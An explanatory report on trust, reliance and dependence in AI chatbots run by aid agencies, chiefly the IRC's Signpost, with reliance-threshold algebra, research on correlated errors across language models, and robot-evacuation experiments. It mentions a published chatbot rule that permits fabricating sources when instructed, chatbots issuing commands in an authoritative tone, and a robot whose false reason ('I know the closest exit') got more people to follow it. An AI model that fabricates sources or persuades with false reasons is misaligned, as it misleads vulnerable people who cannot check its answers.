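# Trust and dependence in AI services offered as public or humanitarian help

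## What AI support services are and who runs them

An AI support service uses an AI system to answer people who seek public, humanitarian or emotional help, with or without human staff involved. It is usually a chatbot on a website or in a messaging app. People type questions about, for example, a benefit claim, a residence permit or a place to sleep, and get an answer within seconds. Governments, aid agencies, charities and companies all run such services. The British government, for example, runs GOV.UK Chat.

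Signpost, a project of the refugee aid organisation International Rescue Committee (IRC), ran for years without generative AI. Since 2015, its staff and local partners have published information for people in crisis on websites and social media, and answered their messages by hand. A language model now drafts some of those answers.

### From a question to an answer

Beaty (2024), in *AI could help scale humanitarian responses*, gives a sample query that the IRC shared with the Associated Press. A woman from El Salvador who is travelling through Mexico to the United States with her son is looking for shelter and for services for her son, and the chatbot sends her a list of nearby providers. Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* explains how an early version of the chatbot produced such answers, using the example of a man in Baghdad who asks on WhatsApp how to get a passport.

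Software called the router first sorts the message by what the sender seems to want: contact details, information about services, or a human being. It picks out search terms and converts them into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Signpost stores its almost 30,000 articles and its lists of local services in the same form. The software then looks for the stored passages closest to the question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the texts have little in common.

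The software combines the best passages with the question and 166 standing instructions, then sends them to a large language model, which produces text based on patterns in its training data. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. One instruction restricts the model to what the articles contain and requires it to indicate when they don't contain an answer. The method leaves the model much less to invent, but the model still writes every sentence and may not follow the instruction. Retrieval also doesn't correct an outdated article, so a shelter that closed last week stays on the list until somebody removes it.

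Before the woman sees the draft, a second, smaller model checks it against 58 further rules and rewrites whatever breaks them. One rule requires staff to be alerted immediately when a user mentions self-harm. Another, as Signpost published it, calls for a list of sources and includes the instruction to "never fabricate fake sources unless specifically instructed to". That exception has no obvious use in a service for refugees. Because the checker is also a model, it can make the same kinds of mistake as the one it checks.

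The last step is human handover, passing a conversation from the AI to a person who can act on it. In the version the explainer describes, Signpost was still building this. Beaty reported that by November 2024 staff were taking over the complex and sensitive queries. Annan (2026), research chief of the International Rescue Committee (IRC), writes in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why* that in the pilots a human handled every response before it went out, because too many drafts failed the IRC's own tests. The most sensitive questions, Annan adds, never reached the model. The IRC has since described pilots in eight countries, some of which let the AI deal with users directly. A Signpost user may therefore be dealing with a person, an AI with a human editor, or an AI alone, and would have a hard time telling which from the chat window.

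In an early FAQ on generative AI, Signpost judged chatbots "insufficient" for the complex needs of the people it serves. When testing began, its protection officers (the staff responsible for users' safety) noticed that the chatbot tended to give people orders in an authoritative tone. A frightened person may well take such a tone as a sign of competence. Signpost responded by adding a fourth standard to its quality rules, under which the chatbot should state its limits and suggest steps instead of commanding them.

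### The parties behind the chat window

At least four parties stand behind an answer like the one the woman in Mexico received, and they see and control different things.

The operator is the organisation that runs the service, sets its instructions and decides what happens to the data. The IRC operates Signpost, and local organisations vet the information. The operator can read the conversation, the draft and any correction a moderator made. It can also change nearly everything the user encounters, from the articles to when a human steps in, and these changes may not be visible in the chat.

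The model supplier is the company whose AI model the operator uses. Signpost has used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The supplier receives whatever text the operator's software sends, including the user's question, and decides how the model behaves, what it costs and when to retire old versions. The IRC told Beaty that its suppliers had agreed not to train models on the data, and that it works to remove personal information and location. Both measures help, but an agreement about training doesn't establish how long a supplier stores messages or who can demand to see them, and location is hard to remove from a question about shelter when the answer depends on it.

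A small charity will probably get worse terms than the IRC did. Vinck and Pham, in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, expect the default tool in aid work to be a commercial product on private infrastructure, under terms that few organisations read, let alone negotiate. They co-founded KoboToolbox, an open-source data collection platform that many aid agencies use, so they have a stake in the open-source alternative. Other companies carry the messages but don't write them. For Signpost, these include WhatsApp and Zendesk, which makes the customer service software.

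Funders mostly see totals. For example, the data.org foundation's challenge programme helped pay for the International Rescue Committee's (IRC's) AI work, and its impact report, *AI that Works for All*, records the IRC's outcome as a count, beginning with 9,202 people served. Funders can't edit a service's answers, but they influence what the operator builds, what it counts and how long the money lasts. Some of the companies that supply the IRC project's technology also helped pay for it. The IRC lists Google.org (Google's philanthropic arm), Zendesk and Anthropic among those that gave seed capital or in-kind support. This isn't evidence of improper influence, but it suggests that an operator who wanted to change suppliers might have to consider its relationship with a donor.

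The host government, meaning the government of the country where the user is, may have no access to the chat. It still makes the rules that the articles describe, and it can obstruct an operator or demand its data. In some places it is a partner. For example, the IRC works with the education ministries of three states in northeast Nigeria to run aprendIA, a chatbot that coaches teachers through messaging apps and has grown there from about 400 teachers to 4,700. The ministry's involvement probably gives teachers a reason to trust the service. But someone without papers may fear the government, and Beaty warns that an operator of these tools could accidentally share data with an oppressive one.

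Function creep is the use of data or access for purposes beyond the one people gave it for, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. Vinck and Pham imagine an AI system that combines safeguarding reports, survey answers and location data to give households a risk level. A family could lose its assistance because of a mistake, and it would not know how its risk level was decided or how to contest it.

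### When several services are really one

Several AI support services form an AI network if they share a model, a data store or an operator, whether or not users can see the link. Beaty reports that the IRC is building a "network of AI chatbots", which it wants to offer free to other aid organisations that lack the staff to deal with technology companies themselves. When Signpost announced its AI prototyping lab, it said the thousands of local organisations it knows were possible customers for the lab's products. The IRC's own services already extend well beyond Signpost. They include aprendIA and ALMA, an assistant for refugees and other newcomers in the United States. The agent-building platform that came out of Signpost can also be used for education, resettlement and anti-trafficking work.

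Users see little of this. In Italy, the International Rescue Committee runs Refugee.Info on Signpost technology, but people who write to it see a local page with its own name, in one of six languages. The man in Baghdad finds his chatbot through an Iraqi site called Simaet Bhatha. The chatbot's greeting comes from "Signpost Bot", but the name will mean nothing to him unless someone explains it.

Sharing articles or a model between services matters most when a user tries to check an answer. If she doubts one service and asks another that uses the same articles or model, the second may repeat the first one's error and leave her more certain of it. Sharing also means that one correction to a common article reaches every service that uses it. A leak from a common data store would likewise affect every service that relies on it.

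### Trust, reliance and dependence

Trust is the willingness to risk harm from another party because one expects it to be competent and well-meaning. The woman in Mexico trusts the service if she types that she has no papers because she expects the people who run it to know what to do with that information and to keep it private. Reliance is acting on what a service says, whether or not one trusts it. She relies on the service if she walks to the first shelter on its list.

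She can rely on the service without trusting it. Suppose it is getting dark, her phone is nearly flat, and she has no other address. She suspects that the list is old and half expects the police to read the chat. She goes anyway, because a night on the street with a child is worse. Her outside option, the best help she could get without the service, is close to nothing, and that drives her decision. The worse a person's outside option, the less we can infer about their trust from their reliance. For the same reason, a growing number of users isn't proof that people trust a service, though operators and funders may be tempted to read it that way.

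Overtrust means trusting a service more than its reliability warrants. An asylum seeker overtrusts a chatbot if he accepts its answer about an appeal deadline without calling his lawyer, when that answer comes from a year-old article. The same chatbot may deserve full trust on a clinic's opening hours, so overtrust depends more on the kind of question than on the service as a whole.

A user is dependent on a service if losing it would leave them clearly worse off because other help, skills or contacts have gone. Frequent use alone isn't dependence. For example, a man who consults a chatbot every day while a nearby advice office stays open is a heavy user. If the office closes because the chatbot has taken over its caseload, he becomes dependent even though his habits haven't changed.

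A vulnerable user is a person whose need, distress, age, legal status or isolation makes it hard to check, refuse or leave a service. Examples are a fifteen-year-old who travels alone and can't read the local language, and, temporarily, an experienced lawyer who has fled to a country whose asylum law she doesn't know. Annan, who argues for more AI in aid work, concedes that nobody is less able than people in crisis to refuse a technology, dispute its mistakes or stop using it. They lack an exit option, meaning a way to refuse or leave the service without losing the help.

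### Why aid organisations deploy them

The plainest reason is that funding has fallen while need has not. According to the OECD (2026), official development assistance from its main group of donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to 174.3 billion dollars, the largest annual drop on record. In June the OECD (2026) put the fall at 23.3%. These figures cover all development aid. For emergency work, the International Rescue Committee's *Humanitarian Aid at the Cutting Edge* (2026) reports a 40% drop in funding compared with 2022, and says that USAID, the American aid agency, cancelled 83% of its grants.

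The number of forcibly displaced people, one measure of need, fell slightly from a record 123.2 million at the end of 2024 to 117.8 million at the end of 2025, according to Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* (2026). But the UN refugee agency received about half of the funding it requested in 2024 and only 36% in 2025, and its workforce has shrunk from nearly 20,000 to under 12,000. Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026) reports that the World Food Programme plans to help about a third of the at least 266 million people who face acute hunger. Vinck and Pham call AI the technology of humanitarian austerity, which seems fair given these figures.

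The other reason is reach. The International Rescue Committee (IRC) says that Signpost has served more than 20 million people since 2015, in roughly thirty countries. That number comes from the operator, and most of it dates from before the chatbot. The word "reached" is also used loosely. The announcement of the prototyping lab gave a figure of 78 million people reached, at a time when Signpost counted 12 million users. A more telling figure, from Annan, is that nearly 591,000 of the 20 million, about 3%, had one-to-one guidance from a moderator. The IRC says its research showed that this personal help made the difference but was difficult to scale. The IRC's stated goal in 2024 was to reach half of all displaced people, about 60 million, within three years. No foreseeable budget would pay for enough moderators to talk to them, and a language model can offer at least an imitation of the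 conversation for very little money.

### What aid workers do already

Humanitarian staff have often started using AI tools before their organisations had a formal policy on them. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that builds data tools, surveyed 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories in May and June 2025. The Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) reports that 93% had used AI tools and 22% had a formal AI policy at work. The two organisations repeated the survey in January 2026 and received 1,729 responses. The Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) puts use at 95.3% and policies at 23.3%. Three in ten respondents now used AI agents, which are tools that take actions on a user's behalf.

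The respondents chose themselves, and the organisers recruited largely through their own online learning networks, which they admit probably attracted people comfortable with technology. The share of all aid workers who use AI is therefore probably lower than the survey found. (Data Friendly Space also owns an AI platform for the sector.) The policy gap seems more reliable, since it barely changed in eight months and differs between types of organisation as one would expect: 39% of respondents at UN agencies reported a policy, compared with 31% at international charities and 13% at local organisations. In *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, Parkinson (2026) adds that volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms were using AI informally before anyone trained them. She also cites an analysis in which only 17% of non-profits said a funder had ever engaged them on AI.

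These surveys cover the tools that staff use for their own work and don't directly cover chatbots that answer the public. But staff tools can also affect chatbot users. About two thirds of respondents who used AI for work used commercial products such as ChatGPT. If a caseworker takes over a difficult conversation from a chatbot and pastes it into one of these products to translate it or draft a reply, the text goes to another model supplier, with which the operator may have no agreement. The user knows she has reached a person but may not realize that her words have also gone to another company.

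Research on these services therefore has to establish when reliance on them is well placed and who gains when it is not. Whether reliance is well placed depends on how often the service is right about the kind of thing the person asks, compared with what she would otherwise use, and on whether she can recover from a wrong answer. Who gains matters because the harms and benefits of a wrong answer fall on different parties. If the shelter on the list turns out to be full, the woman and her son suffer the consequences. The operator has still saved a moderator's time, the supplier has still sold the use of its model, and the funder can still report one more person served.

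## Theory: why people in need rely on help they cannot check

The woman in Mexico can't check the list of shelters before she starts walking. Theories of trust deal with people like her, who have something to lose, depend partly on someone else's competence and intentions to keep it, and can't watch that person closely enough to protect themselves. But most of the theorists were thinking of colleagues or machine operators, who have time to learn whom to trust. A person in crisis often doesn't, and much of what looks like trust in her case may be a lack of alternatives.

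### What the theories of trust predict

Management researchers also define trust as a willingness to risk harm. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, add that a person can have this willingness whether or not they can monitor or control the other party. They argue that it depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a domain, so an employee may trust a colleague with technical analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do the person good for reasons other than profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person accepts. People also differ in their propensity to trust, a fairly stable readiness to trust others in general.

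A person in crisis usually has no history with the AI support service they contact. Mayer and colleagues propose that when people have no information about the other party, their trust depends on their propensity, or general willingness, to trust others. Integrity matters most early on, because people can learn about it from third parties, and benevolence matters more as the relationship develops. If so, a woman's first message to a service that finds shelters depends on how readily she trusts strangers and what she has heard about the organisation, and hardly at all on how good the service is at finding shelters. The paper offers these ideas as propositions about workplaces for others to test. The claim about benevolence may fit chatbots badly, because a language model can produce a warm tone in its first sentence, while a human helper needs weeks to show benevolence.

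It's also unclear whom the user trusts. The definition covers trust in an identifiable party that seems to act of its own will, but the man in Baghdad sees only an Iraqi website and a greeting from "Signpost Bot". In practice he may be trusting the organisation, if he knows which one it is. In *Humanitarian organisations and affected communities*, Pierluigi, de France and Weiss describe the SOLIS bot, which the French aid organisation Solidarités International runs in Lebanon. Many of its users said they preferred the chatbot to human staff on certain topics. The three practitioners interpret this as trust in the organisation, though embarrassment or speed could also explain it. If they are right, people transfer their trust in a name to software they cannot judge separately, as users of GOV.UK Chat may do with the government's name. With SOLIS this is fairly safe, because staff wrote and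 approved every message it can send. If the organisation used a language model under the same name, users might trust it just as much with less reason.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides people's reliance on machines but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automated system but not have time to switch it on. Lee and See focus mainly on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

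Trust should be well calibrated on average, but it should also vary with the kind of question and with the moment, which Lee and See call specificity. A user with highly specific trust would doubt a chatbot's shelter list more in a week when shelters are closing. Few people could adjust their trust this way from a chat window, because every answer is written in the same fluent prose.

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why somebody built it). A person in crisis has little information on performance, since she has no history with the service and may not discover for months that it gave her a wrong deadline. She has none on process, because she cannot see the operator's instructions. That leaves purpose, which she judges by the charity's name and stated aim. Lee and See write that trust with a single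 basis can be volatile, but also that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. So a user might stop using a charity's chatbot after one bad answer, or keep trusting it after far too many.

Gullibility is probably not the main reason people rely on help they cannot check. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. But people need feedback to do that, and someone who uses a support service only once gets very little.

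The philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" distinguishes trust from reliance. We can rely on a machine or on somebody's habits, but we trust people when we count on their goodwill towards us. If reliance fails we are disappointed, and if trust fails we may be betrayed. The woman is disappointed if a shelter on the list closed last week, but an operator who passes her message to the police betrays her, even if every address was correct. Calibrating trust to a system's accuracy doesn't account for betrayal. On Baier's view, if a language model has no goodwill, the woman can only rely on it, and any trust she feels towards it is really a claim on the goodwill of the people who run it.

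### When it makes sense to act on unchecked advice

According to the sociologist Diego Gambetta, whom Mayer and colleagues quote, we trust someone when we think he is likely enough to do us good, or at least no harm, for us to consider cooperating with him. How likely he must be to do so depends on our other options, and a little algebra makes this exact.

Let p be the probability that the advice is right, G the gain if it is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and V the value of the outside option. Acting on the advice is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. A person who wants the best average result acts when

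pG − (1 − p)L > V.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(G + L) > V + L, and therefore

p > (V + L) / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. To compare three people who hold the same opinion of the same service, we set G = 100 and L = 50, which are illustrative values in arbitrary units. For the last column, we assume the service is right nine times in ten, so its advice is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. The column shows the difference between 85 and the person's outside option.

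| Outside option | V | Acts if p is above | Advantage of the service at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advice office nearby | 70 | 0.80 | 15 |
| No help, but no immediate harm | 0 | 0.33 | 85 |
| A night on the street with a child | −40 | 0.07 | 125 |

The mother on the street acts on advice that she thinks is probably wrong. She relies on the service more than the man near the advice office does, but she doesn't trust it more. Under Gambetta's definition, she would count as trusting the service even though she expects it to fail nine times in ten. Mayer and colleagues avoid this by treating a lack of alternatives as a reason to cooperate without trust. However, their main examples of such cooperation involve little or no vulnerability, such as working with a colleague whom a powerful manager would punish for cheating. The mother is more vulnerable than anyone in those examples, and she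 accepts the risk because every alternative is also dangerous.

Crisis can also raise the threshold, because it can make mistakes more harmful. If the mother's loss from a wrong answer is 200 instead of 50, she should act only when p is above 0.53. Someone who asks whether she may skip an asylum hearing has reason to require more confidence in the answer than someone who asks for a bed, even if both are equally desperate.

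The calculation also requires people to estimate p, and their estimates may be very bad. Suppose all three people believe that the service is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 25%. Acting on it is then worth −12.5. Overtrust does the most harm to people with better alternatives. The man near the advice office gives up 70 to use the service, which leaves him 82.5 worse off, while the person with V = 0 loses 12.5. The mother still comes out 27.5 ahead of a night on the street, so she makes the right decision even though her estimate is wrong.

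People may also misjudge the outside option. If the woman hasn't heard of a church shelter two streets away, she decides as though it didn't exist. An operator can therefore increase reliance by leaving other organisations' services off the list, without improving its answers.

### What the operator can ask for

The last column of the table also shows the most that each person would give up before leaving the service. The man near the advice office will give up to 15, in data, money or obedience, before he walks to the office instead. The person with no other help will give up to 85, and the mother up to 125. She might have to fill in a long form about her relatives, let her phone be tracked, or follow an instruction to move to another town. Because she would agree to nearly anything, her agreement is weak evidence of consent.

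An operator can also use this slack by letting the service get worse. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the advice is worth 25 and the man near the office leaves. The mother stays even at p = 0.1, when the advice is worth −35. So the people who could discipline the operator by leaving go first, and those least able to object remain. A service could keep many apparently loyal users after it has become bad.

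Most charities don't want to exploit the people they serve, and law, donors and their own staff may stop those that do. But a user who can't leave can do very little herself to restrain the operator, and from the chat she can't easily tell whether a question improves her answer or serves another purpose.

### Second opinions inside an AI network

A cautious user can ask a second service. How much this helps depends on whether the two services make the same mistakes. Let p now stand for the error rate, the probability that an answer is wrong, and let r be the correlation between the two services' errors. With r = 0 a mistake by one tells us nothing about the other, and with r = 1 they always fail together. Independent services with the same error rate are both wrong with probability p². Correlation adds the covariance of the two errors, r·p(1 − p), so

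P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

If each service is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when r = 0 and 6.4% of the time when r = 0.6. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same, so an answer on which both services agree has a 1.2% chance of being wrong if the services are independent (r = 0) and a 6.9% chance if r = 0.6. The second figure is only slightly better than the 10% chance of error with one service, but a user who sees the two agree will probably feel much surer than that.

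Recent measurements suggest that 0.6 is a realistic correlation between leading models' errors, at least on the tasks researchers have tried. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On a second dataset of 300 pairs about safety, the correlation was 0.60. The paper converts the correlation r among n judges into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is about 1.4 for these three. By the same formula, a user who consults two services with r = 0.6 gets the equivalent of 1.25 independent opinions.

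Other researchers find the same pattern with different models and tasks, though it is often weaker. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine somewhat older models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. When all nine models agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, while nine equally accurate independent models would almost always have been right. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings.

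Buying from different suppliers doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. This rate covers only cases where both models were wrong, so it can't be used as r in the formula. More accurate models shared more of their errors. When two models from different companies, Google and Writer, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A user who consulted services built on those two models would have had no way of knowing that the second was hardly an independent check on the first.

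A model's confidence may not reveal the problem either. In a small exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when a GPT model and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, both mostly gave it with high confidence. Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. The least similar pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

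All these researchers used judging tasks or exam questions rather than real requests for help, such as finding a shelter. An AI support service that retrieves articles gets many of its errors from those articles. If two services in an AI network use the same outdated list, r is close to 1 for that mistake, whichever models they run. If they keep separate and well-maintained lists, r could be much lower than in the laboratory. An operator may therefore reduce shared errors more by separating the sources of information than by adding another model.

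A worse adviser can therefore give a better second opinion. A volunteer at the bus station might be wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as the chatbot, but for unrelated reasons. The volunteer and the chatbot would then both be wrong in the same 2% of cases, compared with 6.4% for the two related chatbots. However, the volunteer would contradict the chatbot in 26% of cases, and someone with a tired child would have to take time to find out who is right.

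Shared errors also matter when services decide who gets help. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, since competent firms agree about weak candidates. Still, a family wrongly refused help because of one agency's software could be refused again at the next agency, and take this as confirmation that the first decision was right.

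### The dispute over aid dependency

Aid workers argued about dependence long before chatbots. They traditionally worried that free food or money weakens people's initiative, so that they stop farming, working or looking after each other. Harvey and Lind (2005), in *Dependency and Humanitarian Relief*, found little evidence for this. They also found little evidence that relief arrives reliably or transparently enough for people to depend on it. Still, the fear of dependency made agencies hesitate to provide aid for long periods. According to ENN's *Dependency and Humanitarian Relief*, a summary of their report, agencies shouldn't ignore the bad effects aid can have, but they shouldn't withhold relief without solid evidence that people's needs have been met.

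They proposed that people in need should know what they are entitled to and be able to count on it while they recover. Maurice Herson, editor of Forced Migration Review, went further in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *In praise of dependency*. He borrows from the psychologist George Kelly the idea that everyone meets their needs through "dispersed dependencies" on family, neighbours, employers, the state and others. On this view, people are independent when they have a full set of dependencies they can count on. A disaster breaks up the set, and aid should fill the gaps until people can restore or replace what they lost. Herson offers an analogy but no data, and admits that he leaves questions about rights and protection open. Still, his idea fits ordinary life better than the ideal of needing nobody.

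Applied to AI support services, this theory implies that people are harmed by losing alternatives, not by using the service heavily. Suppose the advice office closes because of the chatbot, and the outside option of the man who lived nearby falls from 70 to 0. The service is no better, but the operator can now ask him for 85 instead of 15, and he has no means of checking this power.

Harvey and Lind didn't have to consider help that is always available. If people rarely depended on relief partly because it was so irregular, they had a reason to maintain their other sources of help. A chatbot that answers within seconds at any hour removes that reason. People in need should have reliable help, yet that reliability could lead them to let other contacts lapse. Keeping the other sources open costs money, but it protects users without making the chatbot less reliable.

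Given the error studies' findings, counting sources isn't enough either. Someone may use separate chatbots for housing, legal questions and health, but if one operator runs all three on the same model and data store, a single failure or decision can take them all away.

### Is any help better than none?

Supporters of AI in aid can answer much of this by pointing out that most people would otherwise get no help. About 3% of the people Signpost says it has served had one-to-one guidance from a moderator. In the terms used above, someone whose outside option is worth −40 gains from any service that is right more than 7% of the time.

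The argument is strong on scale. For 1,000 people with that outside option, a chatbot that is right 90% of the time improves each person's position by 125, or 125,000 in total. An office that gives perfect advice to 100 of them improves their positions by 140 each, or 14,000 in total. This leaves the other 900 without its advice, and a critic who prefers the office has to explain what they should do.

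People who get no answer from an aid organisation usually still hear something from other sources. IFRC's *Truth, trust and resilience in the humanitarian sector* (2026), a chapter of the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's World Disasters Report, warns that reliable information is hardest to get when people need it most. Participants in a workshop it describes concluded that organisations which take too long to validate their messages leave a gap for harmful content to fill. For example, a person who gets no answer from a charity may ask a smuggler, so her outside option also includes the smuggler's advice.

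But the conclusion depends on the loss from a wrong answer, which is very large for some questions. If bad advice makes an asylum seeker miss the only deadline for an appeal, L might be 500. The threshold for someone with an outside option of −40 then rises to 0.77, and a service that is right 70% of the time is worth −80 to her, twice as bad as having no service. She might have kept asking around if the chatbot hadn't given her an answer. Help can therefore be worse than none, even for someone desperate, when mistakes are irreversible and a confident answer stops the person from looking further.

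A service can also harm someone when its answer is right. If a woman asks for a shelter and the operator's data store leaks to the government she fled, the correct address doesn't make up for the leak. She can't weigh this risk against the benefit if nobody has told her about it, so her decision to use the service doesn't prove that it leaves her better off.

The claim that people would otherwise have "nothing" also needs checking. Pierluigi and colleagues mention Wysa, a mental health chatbot that provides "last resort" support to people who can't reach a human therapist. This is a reasonable use as long as it really is the last resort. They also warn that AI may draw attention and resources away from human contact, and they want organisations to ask what a model is used "in place of" and for whose benefit. If an agency closes its telephone line to pay for a chatbot, it can't defend the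 chatbot by saying that callers have nowhere else to go. It should compare the chatbot with what the same money would otherwise have bought. That could be staff, a simpler chatbot like SOLIS, which can answer fewer questions but can't invent an address, or a mixture in which the language model handles bus times and people handle appeals.

Even where the argument succeeds, it sets a very low standard. The mother on the street gains 125 from a service that is right nine times in ten. If the operator took 120 of that gain in data and obedience, she would still be 5 better off than with no help, and the operator could truthfully say so.

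## Experiments on when people follow AI advice and heed warnings

The algebra predicts that the mother on the street will act on advice she has good reason to doubt, because every alternative is worse. Real people may behave differently. Researchers can test this by giving people an adviser, varying how good it is or seems, and counting how many follow its advice.

### Following a robot out of a fire

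In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a burning building after it had already failed. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and hid the real purpose of the study. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. In some runs the robot went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice on the way. In others it stopped, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down.

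The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the signposted doorway they had entered through. When the robot had made its mistakes before the alarm, every volunteer still followed its directions. People questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

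The researchers suspected that the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure because they were under time pressure. But the familiar way out led through smoke, so even someone who thought little of the robot might have tried the other exit. The volunteers also knew they were in a university study and may have assumed they would be kept safe. They relied on the robot, then, but did not necessarily trust it.

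In later tests on a screen, people obeyed the robot much less. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), by Alan Wagner, one of the 2016 researchers, describes one such test. A robot guided participants through a simulated office to a meeting room, making mistakes in some runs, and then an emergency began. In some runs, a crowd ran the opposite way from the robot's exit. Either one robot led the participant all the way out, or several robots stood along the route and pointed.

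| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, a mistake alone reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points and a crowd alone reduced it by 30, but together they reduced it by more than 63. People seem to forgive an adviser's mistake much more readily when they have nobody else to follow, which fits the idea that reliance depends on the available alternatives.

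A simulated fire doesn't frighten people, however, and Wagner reports mixed results when his laboratory repeated its simulations physically. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2023) describes a return to experiments in real rooms, where a smoke alarm goes off unexpectedly. Nearly seventy people had taken part by then. Nayyar and Wagner were collecting walking speeds and reaction times to build better simulations. The paper doesn't report how many people followed the robot, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 2016 result.

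### Reasons, tone and time

An adviser can get people to follow it again by giving a reason. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested the hardest case from the table, in which the robot had made a mistake and a crowd was running the other way. In an earlier experiment, about 12% of people had followed a silent robot. The share was 22% when the robot asked people to follow it, 25% when it added "because I am a robot", which explains nothing, 32% with "because I am an emergency robot", and 44% with "because I know the closest exit". Only the last two results differed significantly from the silent robot's, so the effect of the empty explanation may be due to chance.

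Both exits were equally far away, so the most effective message gave people a false reason to prefer the robot's exit, and they had no way to check it under time pressure. A much longer explanation convinced no more people than the short one and delayed them by about seven seconds.

*Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. This gives people some protection against an adviser who argues badly, but less against a language model, which can write a plausible justification for a wrong appeal deadline as easily as for the right one.

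Wagner wants evacuation robots to look and sound authoritative so that people obey them, but Signpost's protection officers considered the same tone dangerous in their chatbot. Both positions make sense, because hesitating in a fire can be fatal, while a person with a question about a residence permit usually has time to ask someone else. Wagner also rejects the argument that an untested robot is better than nothing, because such a robot could lead people into danger they would otherwise have avoided.

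A chat window may influence people in the same way as a glowing robot in a smoky corridor. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in unclear images. They reversed their own judgements when a robot disagreed with them, although it disagreed at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen.

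Time seems to matter more. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, summarises earlier studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they'd had little time to observe the situation first. They followed suggestions less blindly when they had enough time to decide after seeing them. A chatbot that tells an asylum seeker that her deadline is three weeks away, and that she has time to call a lawyer, might therefore reduce overtrust more than a general warning about AI would.

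### A chatbot next to the right answer

In November 2023 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company that began as a government unit, tested chatbots on ordinary questions about public services with 5,019 people (*AI chatbots in public services*, 2023). In one task, participants imagined that their landlord had raised the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy. They used a government web page to answer three multiple-choice questions, such as whether the landlord needed their agreement. A second task had three questions about health.

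BIT randomly assigned 1,090 people to see the page alone and everyone else to see it with one of four chatbots. Two were pop-ups in the corner, one plain and one with a cartoon character. The other two filled the page, and one of them stated the risks of AI. The answers were on the page, so everyone could find them without using a chatbot.

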